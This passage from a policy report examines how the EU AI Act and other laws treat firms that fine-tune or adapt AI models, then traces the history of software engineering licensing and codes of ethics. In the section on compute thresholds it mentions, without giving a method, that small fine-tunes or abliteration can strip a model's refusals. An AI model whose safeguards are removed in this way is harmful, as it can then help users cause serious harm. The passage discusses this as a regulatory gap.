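A substantial modification is a change that the original conformity assessment did not foresee and that either affects compliance or alters the intended purpose. CERRE imagines a retailer that buys a system to screen applicants for entry-level jobs. The retailer later uses it to judge existing staff for promotion, feeds it attendance records and adds analysis of video recordings. Those changes are probably substantial. It is less clear whether a change is substantial if the retailer only retrains the system on the past year's applications or lowers the cut-off for its shortlist, or if the vendor replaces the underlying model with a newer one.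 Much depends on what the original assessment anticipated. If a vendor describes its planned changes broadly, it and its customers can make more of them later without a new assessment.

Ordinary office use raises the same difficulty. Staff in a personnel department might use a general assistant to summarise CVs, then to compare candidates, without anyone deciding to build a recruitment tool. CERRE warns that a low threshold would turn many such employers into providers. Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft are among the members that supported or gave input to the paper's series, and they may well prefer a high threshold, but the law does leave the threshold unclear.

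The test also applies to only one system at a time. In another of CERRE's examples, a hospital uses an AI system to score patients' risk before surgery, and a second system on the ward adjusts its alarms to those scores. The first system's vendor recalibrates the scores in a planned update, which is not a substantial modification. The ward system may now miss patients who are deteriorating, although nobody has changed it. The clinic could have the same problem if the assistant passed its urgency ratings to another firm's appointment software.

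Once someone else becomes the provider, the original provider is no longer responsible for that system, but it must help the new provider. Since the 2026 amendments, Article 25 has spelled out that this help includes handing over documentation, disclosing known limitations and failure modes, and giving access for testing. All of this would be very useful to the contractor, but the original provider does not have to provide any of it if it has clearly specified that its system is not to be changed into a high-risk one.

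Providers may have good reason to exclude high-risk uses. Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a general-purpose system counts as high-risk if its provider presents it as broadly applicable and does not consistently exclude such uses. Excluding them may also end the provider's duty to help anyone who puts the system to such a use anyway. The draft adds that a disclaimer in the terms of service has no effect if the marketing promotes the excluded uses. When the draft appeared in May 2026, the Commission was still preparing separate guidelines on Article 25.

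Another paragraph of the article gives the contractor a second way to get help. It requires the provider of a high-risk system and the supplier of any model inside it to agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider needs. Suppliers of open-source components are exempt, unless the component is a general-purpose model. If the assistant ran on Qwen, Alibaba would in principle owe the contractor an agreement, but a three-person firm that downloaded the model from Hugging Face seems very unlikely to get one.

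### The one-third rule for fine-tuners

The Act does not say when a fine-tuned model becomes a new model with a new provider, as the law firm Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) points out. The European Commission tried to fill this gap with its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (July 2025). Under the guidelines, a modifier becomes a model provider only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The indicative threshold is whether the modifier used more than a third of the computing power used to train the original model. The guidelines do not bind the courts, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

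Fine-tuners often don't know how much computing power it took to train the original model. If they can't estimate it either, the threshold becomes a third of 10²⁵ operations (about 3.3 × 10²⁴) for a model with systemic risk. For other models, it is a third of 10²³ operations, where 10²³ is the level above which the Commission normally treats a model as general-purpose.

For some large language models of the dense kind, which use all their weights on every piece of text, the guidelines give an approximate formula for the computing power used in training:

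operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The parameters are the model's weights, and a token is a word or part of a word. Fully fine-tuning a dense model with 70 billion parameters on 100 million tokens takes 6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × 10⁸, or 4.2 × 10¹⁹, operations. The fallback for a model with systemic risk is nearly 80,000 times larger.

When the fine-tuner does know how the original was trained, the number of parameters cancels out because it appears on both sides of the comparison. The threshold is then a third of the original's training tokens. Meta trained its Llama 3 models on about 15 trillion tokens, so someone who updates all the weights of one would need about five trillion to reach the threshold. The Commission chose a relative threshold partly to treat small and large models equally.

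The table applies the rule to several cases. It assumes that the originals with known training data used 15 trillion tokens, that the contractor's transcripts average 1,000 tokens and go through training three times, and that the harmless examples average 200 tokens and go through five times.

| Fine-tuning job | Operations used | Threshold | How far below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion parameters, 100 million tokens; original has systemic risk, computing power unknown | 4.2 × 10¹⁹ | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | About 79,000 times |
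| Same job; original has no systemic risk, computing power unknown | 4.2 × 10¹⁹ | 3.3 × 10²² | About 790 times |
| Same job; original's training data known | 4.2 × 10¹⁹ | 2.1 × 10²⁴ | 50,000 times |
| 8 billion parameters, the contractor's 4,000 transcripts | 5.8 × 10¹⁷ | 2.4 × 10²³ | About 420,000 times |
| 8 billion parameters, 100 harmless examples | 4.8 × 10¹⁵ | 2.4 × 10²³ | 50 million times |

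The contractor would need about 1.7 billion transcripts to reach the threshold. Oddly, the threshold for the same model is 63 times lower when nobody downstream can work out how it was trained, as the second and third rows show. A developer that keeps its training details secret could therefore turn its customers into providers sooner, though hardly any of them would come near either threshold.

A modifier that crossed the threshold would mainly have to document its own changes, summarise the training data it used, and have a copyright policy covering only that data. If the original model has systemic risk, however, the modifier takes on the full safety duties for such models and must notify the Commission. Under the guidelines, control over the weights may be an important factor in deciding who modified the model, so a firm that fine-tunes through an API on OpenAI's servers may not legally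 be the modifier.

### Does computing power track risk?

The Commission calls training compute an imperfect proxy for generality and capability. It prefers this measure to the alternatives because developers can estimate it fairly easily and it combines model size and the amount of data in one number. In its FAQ, the Commission says that the high threshold lets the vast majority of developers build on existing models without an excessive regulatory burden. In its guidelines, it concedes that few modifications may meet the threshold now, and describes the threshold as forward-looking because modifications may use more compute in the future.

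The rule is a sensible trigger for documentation and copyright duties. Someone who adds five trillion tokens has used a lot of new data that the public may want to know about, while a summary of 4,000 call transcripts would help almost nobody. But the rule is a very poor measure of what happens to alignment. The job in the last row of the table is roughly the one that wrecked one Llama model's refusals, and abliteration needs hardly any training.

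The guidelines could be read to cover such cases, because they call the one-third figure only indicative. A fine-tuner who strips the refusals from a model with systemic risk has arguably changed that risk significantly, however little computing power it took. But the Commission's FAQ says that modifiers become providers "only in exceptional circumstances", specifically when they exceed one-third. On that reading, such a fine-tuner has little reason to fear enforcement.

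One of the Commission's arguments for the threshold may matter more to upstream developers. The Commission says the modifier should take over because the original provider of a systemic-risk model cannot reasonably foresee how modifications above the threshold will change the risk. The guidelines do not spell it out, but the natural inference is that the original provider can foresee smaller modifications and should plan for them. A developer about to publish the weights of a very large model would then need to assess what the model can do once somebody has removed its refusals.

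Lowering the threshold would not solve the problem, because a limit low enough to cover the harmful derivatives would cover nearly all the harmless ones too. It would also impose the wrong duties, since a summary of training data does not show whether a model still refuses to help with a poisoning. A duty to test the changed model would be more useful, and several proposals would create one.

### What the 2026 amendments changed

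The EU has postponed most of the duties that would affect the contractor. The EU's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* of 8 July 2026, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amends the AI Act. The rules for the high-risk uses listed in the Act, such as recruitment and emergency triage, now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. The rules for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, apply from 2 August 2028, a year later than planned.

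The regulation attributes the delay to late technical standards and slow preparation by national authorities. The Commission wanted the rules to start applying only once the standards were ready, but the Parliament and the Council insisted on fixed dates, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). The standards may still not be ready by those dates. By October 2026 the standards bodies had published one harmonised standard, on quality management, and were still developing the rest, according to the timeline in the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025).

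Systems already on the market when the rules take effect are exempt from them until someone changes their design significantly, although those meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. The contractor therefore has a reason to launch before December 2027 and then leave the assistant alone, even if a newer model would give callers better advice. It is unclear whether the contractor would keep the exemption if the model's owner retired the old version and the contractor had to switch.

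The regulation also weakened the Act's only general rule about the competence of people who work with AI. Article 4 used to require providers and deployers to ensure that their staff had a sufficient level of AI literacy. They must now take measures to support its development, and the article says that nobody has to reach a specific level. Cuatrecasas reports that the Commission had proposed removing the duty on firms and that the Parliament kept it in this weaker form. The EU reasoned that a strict duty did not suit every kind of firm and burdened small ones in particular, but small firms are also the least likely to employ anyone who knows how fine-tuning can go wrong.

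Small companies also get simplified documentation, lighter expectations for quality management and lower caps on fines, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). The original Act already gave most of this relief to small firms, and the amendments extend it to somewhat larger ones.

The amendments made the law stricter in one area. Since 2 December 2026, the Act has banned systems that generate child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban covers systems designed for this purpose and systems that can foreseeably and reproducibly produce such material because the provider has not taken reasonable safety measures. The regulation's examples of such measures include refusal training and output filters. The ban has no computing threshold, so a small firm that fine-tunes an image model, disables its safeguards and offers it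 as a product can break the law however little training it did.

If the clinic's line opened today, the AI Act would require little of the contractor. It would have to take steps to improve its staff's AI literacy and, under a transparency rule that took effect in August 2026, make sure callers know they are talking to a machine. The Act would not yet require it to test the advice. Liability for a defective product is separate and does not depend on these dates.

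### Where other governments draw the line

| Law | Who it covers among adapters | Status |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 | Fine-tuners who use at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations and spend over $10 million | Vetoed in September 2024 |
| California SB 53 | No separate category; applies to developers of models above 10²⁶ operations | In force since 1 January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Much the same as SB 53 | Signed in December 2025; due to take effect on 1 January 2027 |
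| Colorado SB26-189 | Developers and deployers of tools that influence important decisions about consumers | Signed in May 2026; due to take effect on 1 January 2027 |
| South Korea AI Basic Act | Firms that offer AI products for "high-impact" uses, including medical ones | In force since 22 January 2026, with no fines for at least the first year |
| China's generative AI rules | Firms that offer adapted models to the public | In force since August 2023 |

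Under SB 1047, the original developer would have had to take reasonable care that fine-tunes of its model costing less than $10 million did not pose an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm. Supporters of open models objected that no developer can control what others do with published weights. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill for a different reason. He said a law aimed at the largest and most expensive models might overlook smaller, specialised ones that were just as dangerous. Newsom's criticism also applies to the EU's one-third rule.

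Newsom signed SB 53 a year later. It requires developers of frontier models to publish information about those models and report critical safety incidents. Developers with revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework. The law counts later fine-tuning, along with the original training, towards the threshold of 10²⁶ operations. It is therefore unclear whether a small firm that fine-tunes someone else's frontier model has itself trained one, though the legislature probably did not have such firms in mind.

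The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 treated a model distilled from a frontier model (trained to imitate it) as a frontier model itself if the computing cost exceeded $5 million. But it imposed duties only on developers that had spent over $100 million in total on computing power to train frontier models, so it would have exempted nearly all adapters. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act on the understanding that amendments would bring it closer to SB 53.

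Colorado had the nearest American equivalent to Article 25. Its 2024 law treated anyone who intentionally and substantially modified a high-risk system as a developer if the change created a new, foreseeable risk of discrimination. The state replaced that law before it took effect. The new law covers automated tools that "materially influence" consequential decisions about consumers, and it concentrates on transparency, documentation and consumers' rights, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). The legal blog Byte Back (2026) reports that it drops the earlier duties to manage risks and assess impacts. The AI company xAI has challenged Colorado's legislation in court, which could delay the new law's start.

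Congress could override all of these state laws. The Senate rejected a moratorium on state AI regulation by 99 votes to 1 in 2025, according to a letter from Representative Doris Matsui (2025) and colleagues. An attempt to add one to that year's defence bill also appeared to fail, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tech Industry Drive to Block State AI Laws Hits Wall in Congress* (2025). President Trump issued an executive order against state AI laws in December 2025, and in March 2026 the White House asked Congress to replace them with a national framework by the end of the year, according to the law firm Proskauer. The plan would shield developers from lawsuits and create no new federal regulator, but it probably lacked the support to pass, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump AI Framework Would Preempt State Laws* (2026). An executive order cannot repeal a state statute, so the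 state laws stand unless Congress or a court overrides them.

South Korea's safety duties apply only to models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations. Its rules for high-impact uses apply both to firms that develop AI and to firms that build services with it. A draft decree published in late 2025 would let a service firm rely on the developer's compliance work if the system already complies and the firm does not significantly change what the system does. Otherwise, the firm would have to do that work itself.

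China draws a similar distinction between using a model and changing it. A company that offers a generative AI service capable of influencing public opinion must file it with the authorities after a security assessment. If the company only calls a model that someone else has already filed, it can usually complete a simpler registration with the local internet regulator instead. If it fine-tunes the model first, it generally has to make a full filing, however much computing power the fine-tuning used, although practice varies between provinces. By the end of 2024 the authorities had accepted 302 filings and 105 registrations.

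The Chinese assessment tests refusals directly. The technical standard behind it calls for a bank of at least 500 questions that the model should refuse, and the model must refuse at least 95% of those it is asked. A contractor whose fine-tuning had destroyed the model's refusals would fail this test, but would not necessarily break the EU's rules for models. However, the questions cover political content that the government wants to suppress as well as ordinary dangers, so a model can also fail for truthfully answering questions about Chinese history.

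## Why did software engineering not become a licensed profession?

None of these laws requires the contractor's three developers to hold a qualification before they adapt a model. Doctors and electricians need a licence, which is the state's permission to practise an occupation or use its title, and for decades some software engineers wanted one too. They got furthest in Texas, which recognised software engineering for licensing in 1998, and with a national exam that American states could use from 2013. Only 81 people took the exam in its first five sittings, and the examiners dropped it in 2019. The examiners had something to test by then, but no law stopped unlicensed people from doing most of the work, and employers didn't care whether anyone had a licence.

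### The conference at Garmisch

In October 1968, NATO's Science Committee brought more than fifty manufacturers, users and teachers of computing from eleven countries to Garmisch, Germany, to discuss the trouble with large software projects. The conference report, *Software Engineering* (Naur and Randell, 1969), explains that the organisers chose the phrase "software engineering" to be provocative. It implied that people who made software needed theoretical foundations and practical disciplines like those of established engineers, and didn't yet have them. *Cold War comfort on software engineering's birthday* (The Register, 2008) says that nobody is sure who coined the phrase, but most people credit Friedrich Bauer, the Munich professor who chaired the conference.

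The participants worried most about very large systems. One reported that OS/360, the operating system for IBM's new range of computers, had cost over $50 million a year to prepare and taken at least 5,000 person-years. Another compared the project to building a bridge of unprecedented span, from brand-new materials, for traffic nobody had seen before. In a joint position paper, the first participant and a co-author blamed the habit of combining research, development and production in a single project, and also mentioned unqualified programmers. But several people saw no general crisis. One said payroll and sorting programs gave little trouble, and another thought 99% of computers worked tolerably well.

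A participant named d'Agapeyeff described a hospital that ran all its applications on one computer, on top of layers of software from the manufacturer. If a new version of a lower layer did not do everything the old one had done, the hospital's programs became very expensive to maintain. The clinic's contractor faces a similar problem when the owner of an API replaces the model underneath its assistant.

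In *Crisis, What Crisis?* (2010), the historian Thomas Haigh found the phrase "software crisis" only in editorial passages of the reports on this conference and a second one in Rome in 1969, although participants at Garmisch did speak of a crisis. He also found that almost all the Garmisch participants came from research and worked on systems software, such as operating systems. Managers of companies' data-processing departments and of large industrial software projects were absent. Most of the people who wanted to make software an engineering discipline would therefore not have to hire the engineers.

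In the session on education, the American computer scientist Alan Perlis asked whether software engineering was the same as computer science and what its curriculum should contain. Edsger Dijkstra, a Dutch computer scientist, warned that knowing that some people can build working systems is very different from being able to teach others to do it. Licensing boards later faced a similar difficulty, because examiners can only test an ability that somebody has described.

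### Two societies and one state

In 1993, the two main American computing societies, the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) and the IEEE Computer Society, began working together to develop software engineering as a profession. Their projects included a curriculum, a code of ethics and the Software Engineering Body of Knowledge (SWEBOK), a guide to what a software engineer should know. In 1998 they replaced their original steering committee with a permanent one, the Software Engineering Coordinating Committee. No one was required to follow any of this work, because a professional society can recommend what its members should know but cannot stop other people from writing software.

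Texas could, at least in principle, license software engineers from June 1998, when its engineering board recognised software engineering as a distinct discipline. The legislature had created the board in 1937, after an explosion at the New London School killed nearly 300 students and teachers, according to the board, now called the Texas Board of Professional Engineers and Land Surveyors.

John Speed, a former executive director of the board, explained the decision in *What Do You Mean I Can't Call Myself a Software Engineer?* (1999). For almost four decades the board had licensed people who wrote software under older headings, such as electrical engineering. By the late 1990s the title "software engineer" was so common that the board feared its restrictions on it would cause hardship for people in the field, so it created a licensing route for them.

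The route was narrow. There was no suitable exam, so the board accepted only applicants with long experience. They needed a degree in engineering, computer science or a mathematical or scientific subject, and 16 years of experience, or 12 if their engineering degree was accredited. They also needed nine references, at least five of them from licensed engineers. Someone who had spent a career at a software company might well not know that many.

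The board wanted an exam for less experienced people and asked the two societies to help define what the exam should test. This request made licensing central to a joint project that until then had mostly been about curricula, ethics and knowledge.

### The case for licensing and the ACM's refusal

Supporters of licensing argued from the customer's point of view. David Parnas, a Canadian computer scientist and longtime advocate of licensing, explains in *Software Engineering* (2021) that states began licensing engineers because customers often couldn't tell who was qualified. He compares software to house wiring. Many places forbid an unlicensed person to rewire somebody else's house because bad wiring can start a fire, and few people regard that as an attack on civil liberties. His example of the harm bad software can do is the Boeing 737 MAX, whose software design many people blame for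 two crashes that killed hundreds.

A licence would also give an engineer who is told to release a dangerous product a professional reason to refuse, because licensed engineers are supposed to put public safety before their employer's profit. Parnas expected some employers to dislike licensing for this reason.

Among other supporters, Speed called licensing a logical step for any maturing profession, and some members of an ACM advisory panel hoped that starting the process would bring the field to maturity. Ontario announced its own criteria for licensing software engineers in 1999, and the president of its engineering regulator said that the Year 2000 bug had shown the need for professional accountability.

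The ACM set up a panel in March 1999 to decide whether to support licensing software engineers. Representatives of the Texas board told the panel that they wanted licensing to assure public safety. According to *Not Now, Not Like This*, a column explaining the ACM's position, the panel agreed that no licence possible at the time could do that. A structural engineer who approves a building can check the design against a building code, but software engineers had no equivalent standard for programs, or even an adequate vocabulary for discussing whether a program's structure was sound.

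In May 1999, the ACM's governing council voted to oppose licensing as premature and ineffective against software quality problems. A minority of the panel had thought that states would license software engineers anyway and that the ACM should help them do it well. The majority feared that helping would look like an endorsement and persuade the public that somebody knew how to guarantee safe software. Several council members also suspected that the engineering bodies wanted the licensing fees, because traditional engineering was attracting relatively fewer people than software. But ACM members had their own interests too, and *Not Now, Not Like This* warned readers who worked as consultants that the Texas scheme could affect them significantly.

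The ACM also created a task force on safety-critical software, chaired by Nancy Leveson and John Knight. The task force reported that everyone seeking an engineering licence had to answer questions on subjects such as fluid mechanics and thermodynamics, according to *ACM's Position on the Licensing of Software Engineers* (White and Simons, 2002). These subjects lie outside software engineering, and studying them could take time from more relevant ones. A separate licence with its own exams was not an option, because the only legal way to become a licensed software engineer was to become a licensed professional engineer.

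The council came to believe that the joint committee was now mainly helping Texas. In June 2000 the council called the committee's work on licensing misguided and withdrew. White, the ACM's chief executive, and Simons, a former ACM president, also explained that the public would take a licence as an authoritative statement that its holder could produce consistently reliable software, which the council thought the field knew too little to promise.

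This was a demanding standard. An engineering licence normally certifies minimum competence, and civil engineers are licensed even though some bridges fail. No profession could license its members if it had to prove that they never endangered anyone. Still, the Texas board had invited the objection by saying it wanted to assure public safety. The complaint about fluid mechanics was easier to answer, because examiners could change the exam, and they later did.

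### Four years on in Texas

Texas law exempted most people who wrote software from licensing. Under the industrial exemption, as Speed described it, engineers who worked full-time for one company needed no licence to work on its facilities or products, as long as they didn't use the title outside the company or offer their services to anyone else. The staff of a company that made heart monitors could therefore write the monitors' software without a licence, but an independent consultant hired to write the same code would need one.

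The scheme's critics at the ACM had emphasized this point. Companies use their own employees to build the safety-critical systems that the public depends on, so a rule for consultants would probably do little for safety.

In *A Rice University Perspective on Software Engineering Licensing*, two professors at Rice, in Houston, reviewed the results of licensing after four years. They had feared that it would force universities to seek accreditation and hand control of their courses to outside assessors, and that it would shut leading researchers out of consulting. Neither had happened, because licensing had "practically no effect, either positive or negative". No student had asked them about it, and their graduates at Texas software companies reported that it was "basically invisible" there. The only consequence they could find at Rice was that they had renamed their software engineering course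 "software construction".

The professors had opposed licensing from the start, and their evidence was anecdotal, but the later exam figures are consistent with it. They also had a plausible explanation. Civil engineers often work alone or in small firms and sell directly to governments and the public, whereas most independent software developers sell to corporations. The professors thought corporations could tell professionals from charlatans. That may be true of an oil company, but it is much less true of a clinic that hires a three-person firm and has nobody on staff who can judge the work.

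### A national exam

Supporters concluded that software engineers needed their own exam. *Alliance Builds Support for Software Engineering PE Exam* (2009), from the National Society of Professional Engineers, reports that the Texas board closed its licensing route for experienced engineers in 2006, so by early 2009 applicants had to pass the exam for another discipline. Laplante, Kalinowski and Thornton, who helped develop the new exam, say in *A Principles and Practices Exam Specification to Support Software Engineering Licensure* (2012) that Texas stopped licensing software engineers in 2009 to wait for that exam.

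The National Council of Examiners for Engineering and Surveying (NCEES), which writes the exams that state boards use, would develop a new one only if at least ten boards wanted it. A consortium that included the Texas board, NSPE and the IEEE Computer Society set out to persuade them, and by early 2009 it had letters of support from eight boards. In a survey of Computer Society members, three in five respondents favoured licences for software engineers whose work affected public health, safety and welfare, but only 781 of the 3,500 members surveyed responded, and people who cared about licensing were probably more likely to reply.

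To decide what to test, Laplante and colleagues surveyed practitioners about 186 activities and areas of knowledge. Respondents rated each from 0 to 4 by how important it was for a newly licensed engineer who had to protect the public. The survey reached 4,386 working email addresses, and 323 people (7.4%) completed it. The average rating was at least 2.5 for 152 of the items. A committee used the results to plan an 80-question exam covering nine areas. Requirements, meaning what a system is supposed to do, had the most questions (17%), followed by design (14%) and safety, security and privacy (14%).

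Laplante and colleagues expected ten states to require licences for work on software that could affect public safety once the licensing exam was available in 2013, and the rest of the country to follow. But few people took the exam. NCEES, which ran it, counted 81 candidates in the first five annual sittings, a quarter of the number who had completed the survey about what to test. Texas alone has more than 65,000 licensed engineers, according to its engineering board. NCEES rules require a review when an exam has fewer than 50 first-time candidates over two consecutive sittings. Only 19 people registered for the April 2018 sitting, and NCEES decided to end the exam after April 2019.

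The design of the qualification explains some of this. Candidates first had to pass a general exam in the fundamentals of engineering, which IEEE-USA InSight, a publication of the IEEE's American arm, called an obstacle for many competent software engineers. The examiners had tried to deal with this problem by changing the electrical version of the exam. From January 2013, it became "Electrical, Computer, and Software" and was to have substantial sections on software, according to IEEE's *Software Engineering Practice Standards* (2012), a draft guide for state boards. The change evidently did not attract many candidates.

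The figure of 81 also leaves out software engineers who took the computer engineering exam, which covers the software inside devices. But a better syllabus probably would not have turned 16 candidates a year into thousands. Most people who write software had no legal need for a licence, and preparing for two exams is a lot of work for something no employer has asked for.

### Canada and the word "engineer"

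Canada's engineering bodies had more power than their American counterparts and used it more aggressively. According to Seidman's *The Emergence of Software Engineering Professionalism*, the national council of engineering regulators, now called Engineers Canada, had registered "engineer" and "engineering" as trademarks and took legal action based on them to keep software engineering degrees inside engineering faculties. It sued Memorial University of Newfoundland for offering a software engineering programme outside its engineering faculty.

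The two sides agreed to send the dispute to a panel, and the university stopped using the term. ITBusiness.ca's *Who are you calling a software engineer?*, written almost three years later, reported that the regulators and the Canadian Information Processing Society, which represents computing professionals, were still deadlocked. By then the regulators had also asked Microsoft to stop using the name "Microsoft Certified Systems Engineer" in Canada. Microsoft wrote to certificate holders, urging them to use only the initials. One holder complained that the certificate meant something everywhere else in the world.

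The head of the regulators' council told ITBusiness.ca "It's just a name" and suggested using "software expert" or "software developer" instead of "software engineer". This was reasonable advice for a graduate who wanted to avoid trouble with the regulators, but it also showed a weakness in the regulators' case. Although a restricted title helps customers recognise people who have met a standard, it doesn't stop anyone else from writing the same software under another title.

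Canadian provinces did license software engineers. Ontario's 1999 rules let people without an accredited engineering degree qualify by passing written exams or by having more experience than usual. British Columbia began licensing them at about the same time, and Alberta was doing so by 2008.

Alberta has since stopped restricting who can use the title "software engineer". In 2022, more than thirty leaders of its technology companies wrote to the premier to complain that APEGA, the province's engineering regulator, was discouraging workers from moving to Alberta by effectively taking control of the title, according to BetaKit's *Government of Alberta proposes changes to clear path for tech firms*. The government introduced a bill in November 2023 to let anyone use it. Within days, Engineers Canada and the provincial and territorial regulators objected in *Canada's engineering regulators united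 in opposition to Alberta's Bill 7* (2023) that the change disregarded the ethical commitment and expertise an engineer needs.

The legislature passed the bill anyway. A court also ruled against the regulator, largely on the grounds that a software engineer was not a professional engineer under the existing act, according to Mondaq's *Software engineer an industry norm or a professional designation*. The regulator appealed.

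The new law changes only the rules on job titles. According to APEGA's *Notification of Changes to the Engineering and Geoscience Professions Act* (2023), anyone who practises engineering in the technology industry still needs a licence, and companies that provide engineering services still need a permit. The title "professional engineer" also remains restricted. The public has therefore lost little formal protection. However, a rule about practice is harder to enforce than a rule about job titles, because regulators must first decide which software counts as engineering.

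### What licensing needed

A licensing exam needs a stable body of knowledge that most practitioners accept. SWEBOK was supposed to provide one. The ACM left that project too in 2000, because it saw the work as a step towards licensing. The IEEE Computer Society continued and published the guide in 2004. Parnas thinks any such guide will fail because the subject is huge, much of it becomes irrelevant within a few years, and people disagree about which parts matter. He would instead test what people can do, such as applying a few lasting principles to a design.

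The 2013 exam shows that examiners could nonetheless agree on a test. The survey behind it established what practitioners considered important, but not whether people who passed wrote safer software than people who failed. The ACM's central objection was therefore still unanswered when the exam ended. But few professions have solid evidence of this kind, so the lack of it is unlikely to be the main reason software engineers stayed unlicensed.

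Regulators also need to know where the occupation begins and ends. People who write software range from accountants with spreadsheets to teams building flight controls, and requiring all of them to have a licence would be absurd. Texas defined engineering as work that needs an engineering education to do adequately, a definition Speed admitted was circular. In 1999 he counted the software in electrical devices as engineering, but not most financial systems. Yet the board's 2011 criteria, as quoted by Laplante and colleagues, listed information and financial systems among the relevant kinds of work.

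A boundary based on risk makes more sense. The IEEE guide recommended requiring a licensed engineer wherever a software failure could endanger life, health or property. But almost any business program can endanger property. The guide limited the requirement to high-risk software and left each state board to decide what counted as high-risk. Steve McConnell, who writes books on programming, suggested that only the 5–10% of software engineers who worked on safety-critical systems needed licences, according to Black Marble's *You need a license to touch that (revised 18 years on)*.

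That share would not have been unusual for engineers. Black Marble cites McConnell's figures for 1996, when 44% of American civil engineering graduates had licences, compared with 23% of mechanical, 9% of electrical and 8% of chemical engineering graduates. Software engineers are more like electrical engineers than civil engineers in this respect, because many work for companies that make products.

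A licence also has to keep unlicensed people from doing the work it covers. The Texas exemption for private employees dates from 1965, when industry persuaded the legislature that the earlier rule was too restrictive. *The Texas Engineering Practice Act* has listed computer software among a company's exempt products since at least 2003, and the exemption is still in the board's 2026 edition of the state's engineering laws and rules. The same provision lets the board require a licensed engineer to design and approve particular products when this is necessary for public safety. In principle, the board could have used this power to require licensed engineers for dangerous software, one product at a time, without a new law covering every programmer.

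Parnas considers progress on licensing almost inconsequential without "demand-side legislation", meaning laws that reserve certain products and services for licensed professionals. However, even a strict state law would have limited reach. A state can inspect a building within its borders before anyone moves in, but a company can write software elsewhere and sell it in every state the same day.

A qualification that the law does not require depends on demand from employers. By 1999, British software engineers had been able to register as chartered engineers for almost a decade, on much the same terms as civil engineers. In a sidebar to Speed's article, the consultant Trevor Burridge reported that only a small minority had done so. Job advertisements asked for programming languages and tools. Because few applicants had chartered status, employers did not mention it, and so few applicants sought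 it.

The IEEE Computer Society had similarly modest results with a voluntary certificate for experienced developers, which it launched in 2002. Candidates answered 180 questions in three and a half hours at testing centres in many countries. Six years after the launch, Seidman counted just over 600 holders worldwide, while the society had more than 50,000 members.

Employers did not create a demand for licensed software engineers. Courts might have done so by treating bad programming as professional malpractice, but American judges have mostly declined to. Employers could therefore avoid the trouble of finding licensed developers and take on little extra legal risk. The lack of a legal requirement and the lack of demand were probably the main obstacles to licensing. The examiners eventually produced a test, and the boards could have started with an obviously dangerous category such as medical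 devices, but neither step would have given an ordinary programmer at an exempt company a reason to apply for a license.

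## Did codes of ethics, standards or tools change how software was built?

Standards and tools changed how people built software, while codes of ethics had little measurable effect. Standards worked best in aviation and medicine, where a company needs a regulator's approval before it can sell a risky product. Better tools prevented whole classes of error, even for programmers who had never read a code of ethics. More recently, governments have tried to make software vendors responsible for the security of their products, through a mostly voluntary policy in the United States and a binding law in the EU.

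### What the codes ask and who enforces them

The two American computing societies disagreed over licensing but, according to Communications of the ACM, the leaders of both unanimously approved a code of ethics. An earlier draft put the product first among its eight principles, but the final version put the public first.

The IEEE Computer Society's *Code of Ethics*, from 1999, applies to anyone who claims or hopes to be a software engineer. It requires engineers to be honest about the limits of their competence, test their software adequately and approve it only if they have a "well-founded belief" that it is safe. Managers must not punish anyone for raising ethical concerns. A contractor that connected an untested assistant to the clinic's telephone would clearly breach the code.

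A newer code from the ACM (2018) covers everyone who works in computing and requires "extraordinary care" with the risks of machine learning. If developers can't reliably predict a system's future risks, as is often the case with fine-tuned models, they must reassess it frequently or not deploy it. Developers who find they lack necessary expertise must tell the client, who can give them time to learn, hire somebody else or drop the project.

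The ACM's ethics committee handles complaints that members have broken the code. Under the ACM's 2022 enforcement procedures, penalties include a letter of admonishment, a ban from conferences or publications, and expulsion. A complaint must normally arrive within 180 days of the violation, although a fault in an adapted model could easily take longer to show up. If a case goes to the full council, three-quarters of all its members must vote for a penalty. A publication ban could badly hurt an academic, but the contractor's developers may not be ACM members, and even if they were expelled, they could go on selling triage assistants.

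### An experiment with the ACM code

*Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* (McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill, 2018) tested whether seeing the ACM's code of ethics changes what people say they would do. The study asked 63 software engineering students and 105 American professionals with at least five years' experience to imagine joining a company as a lead developer. It told 78 of them that the ACM code was the backbone of the company's culture, and gave them a short version and a link to the full text. It told the other 90 only that the company had strong ethical standards.

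Each participant then faced 11 dilemmas, most based on questions programmers had posted online, and chose between two actions or answered "unsure". One dilemma resembled the Volkswagen scandal, in which cars ran software that detected emissions tests and cut pollution only during them.

Seeing the code of ethics made no statistically significant difference to how students or professionals answered any of the dilemmas. In the Volkswagen case, 21 of the 49 professionals who had seen the code (43%) were willing to write software that evaded the emissions test, compared with 21 of the 56 who had not (38%).

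However, the experiment could have missed a moderate effect. For an answer that half of people choose, the standard error of the difference between groups of 49 and 56 is

√(0.25/49 + 0.25/56) ≈ 0.10

or about 10 percentage points. A difference normally has to be about twice that size to count as significant, and the correction for testing 11 dilemmas raised the bar further. In the dilemma about a duty to report a problem, 71% of the professionals who had seen the code chose one of the answers, against 59% of the others. That gap could be chance, or it could be a useful effect in a study that was too small to confirm it.

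The comparison group had also just read that their new employer cared about ethics, so the experiment compared the code of ethics with a general appeal to ethics rather than with no mention of ethics. Participants only reported what they would do, with no manager pressing them to meet a deadline.

News of the real Volkswagen scandal may have had more influence. None of the 19 students who recognised the story would write the cheating software, while 12 of the other 44 would. McNamara and colleagues suggest teaching developers to connect their decisions with well-known scandals. This is sensible, but the students were not randomly assigned to know about Volkswagen, and those who follow the news may differ in other ways.

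### Somebody else's job

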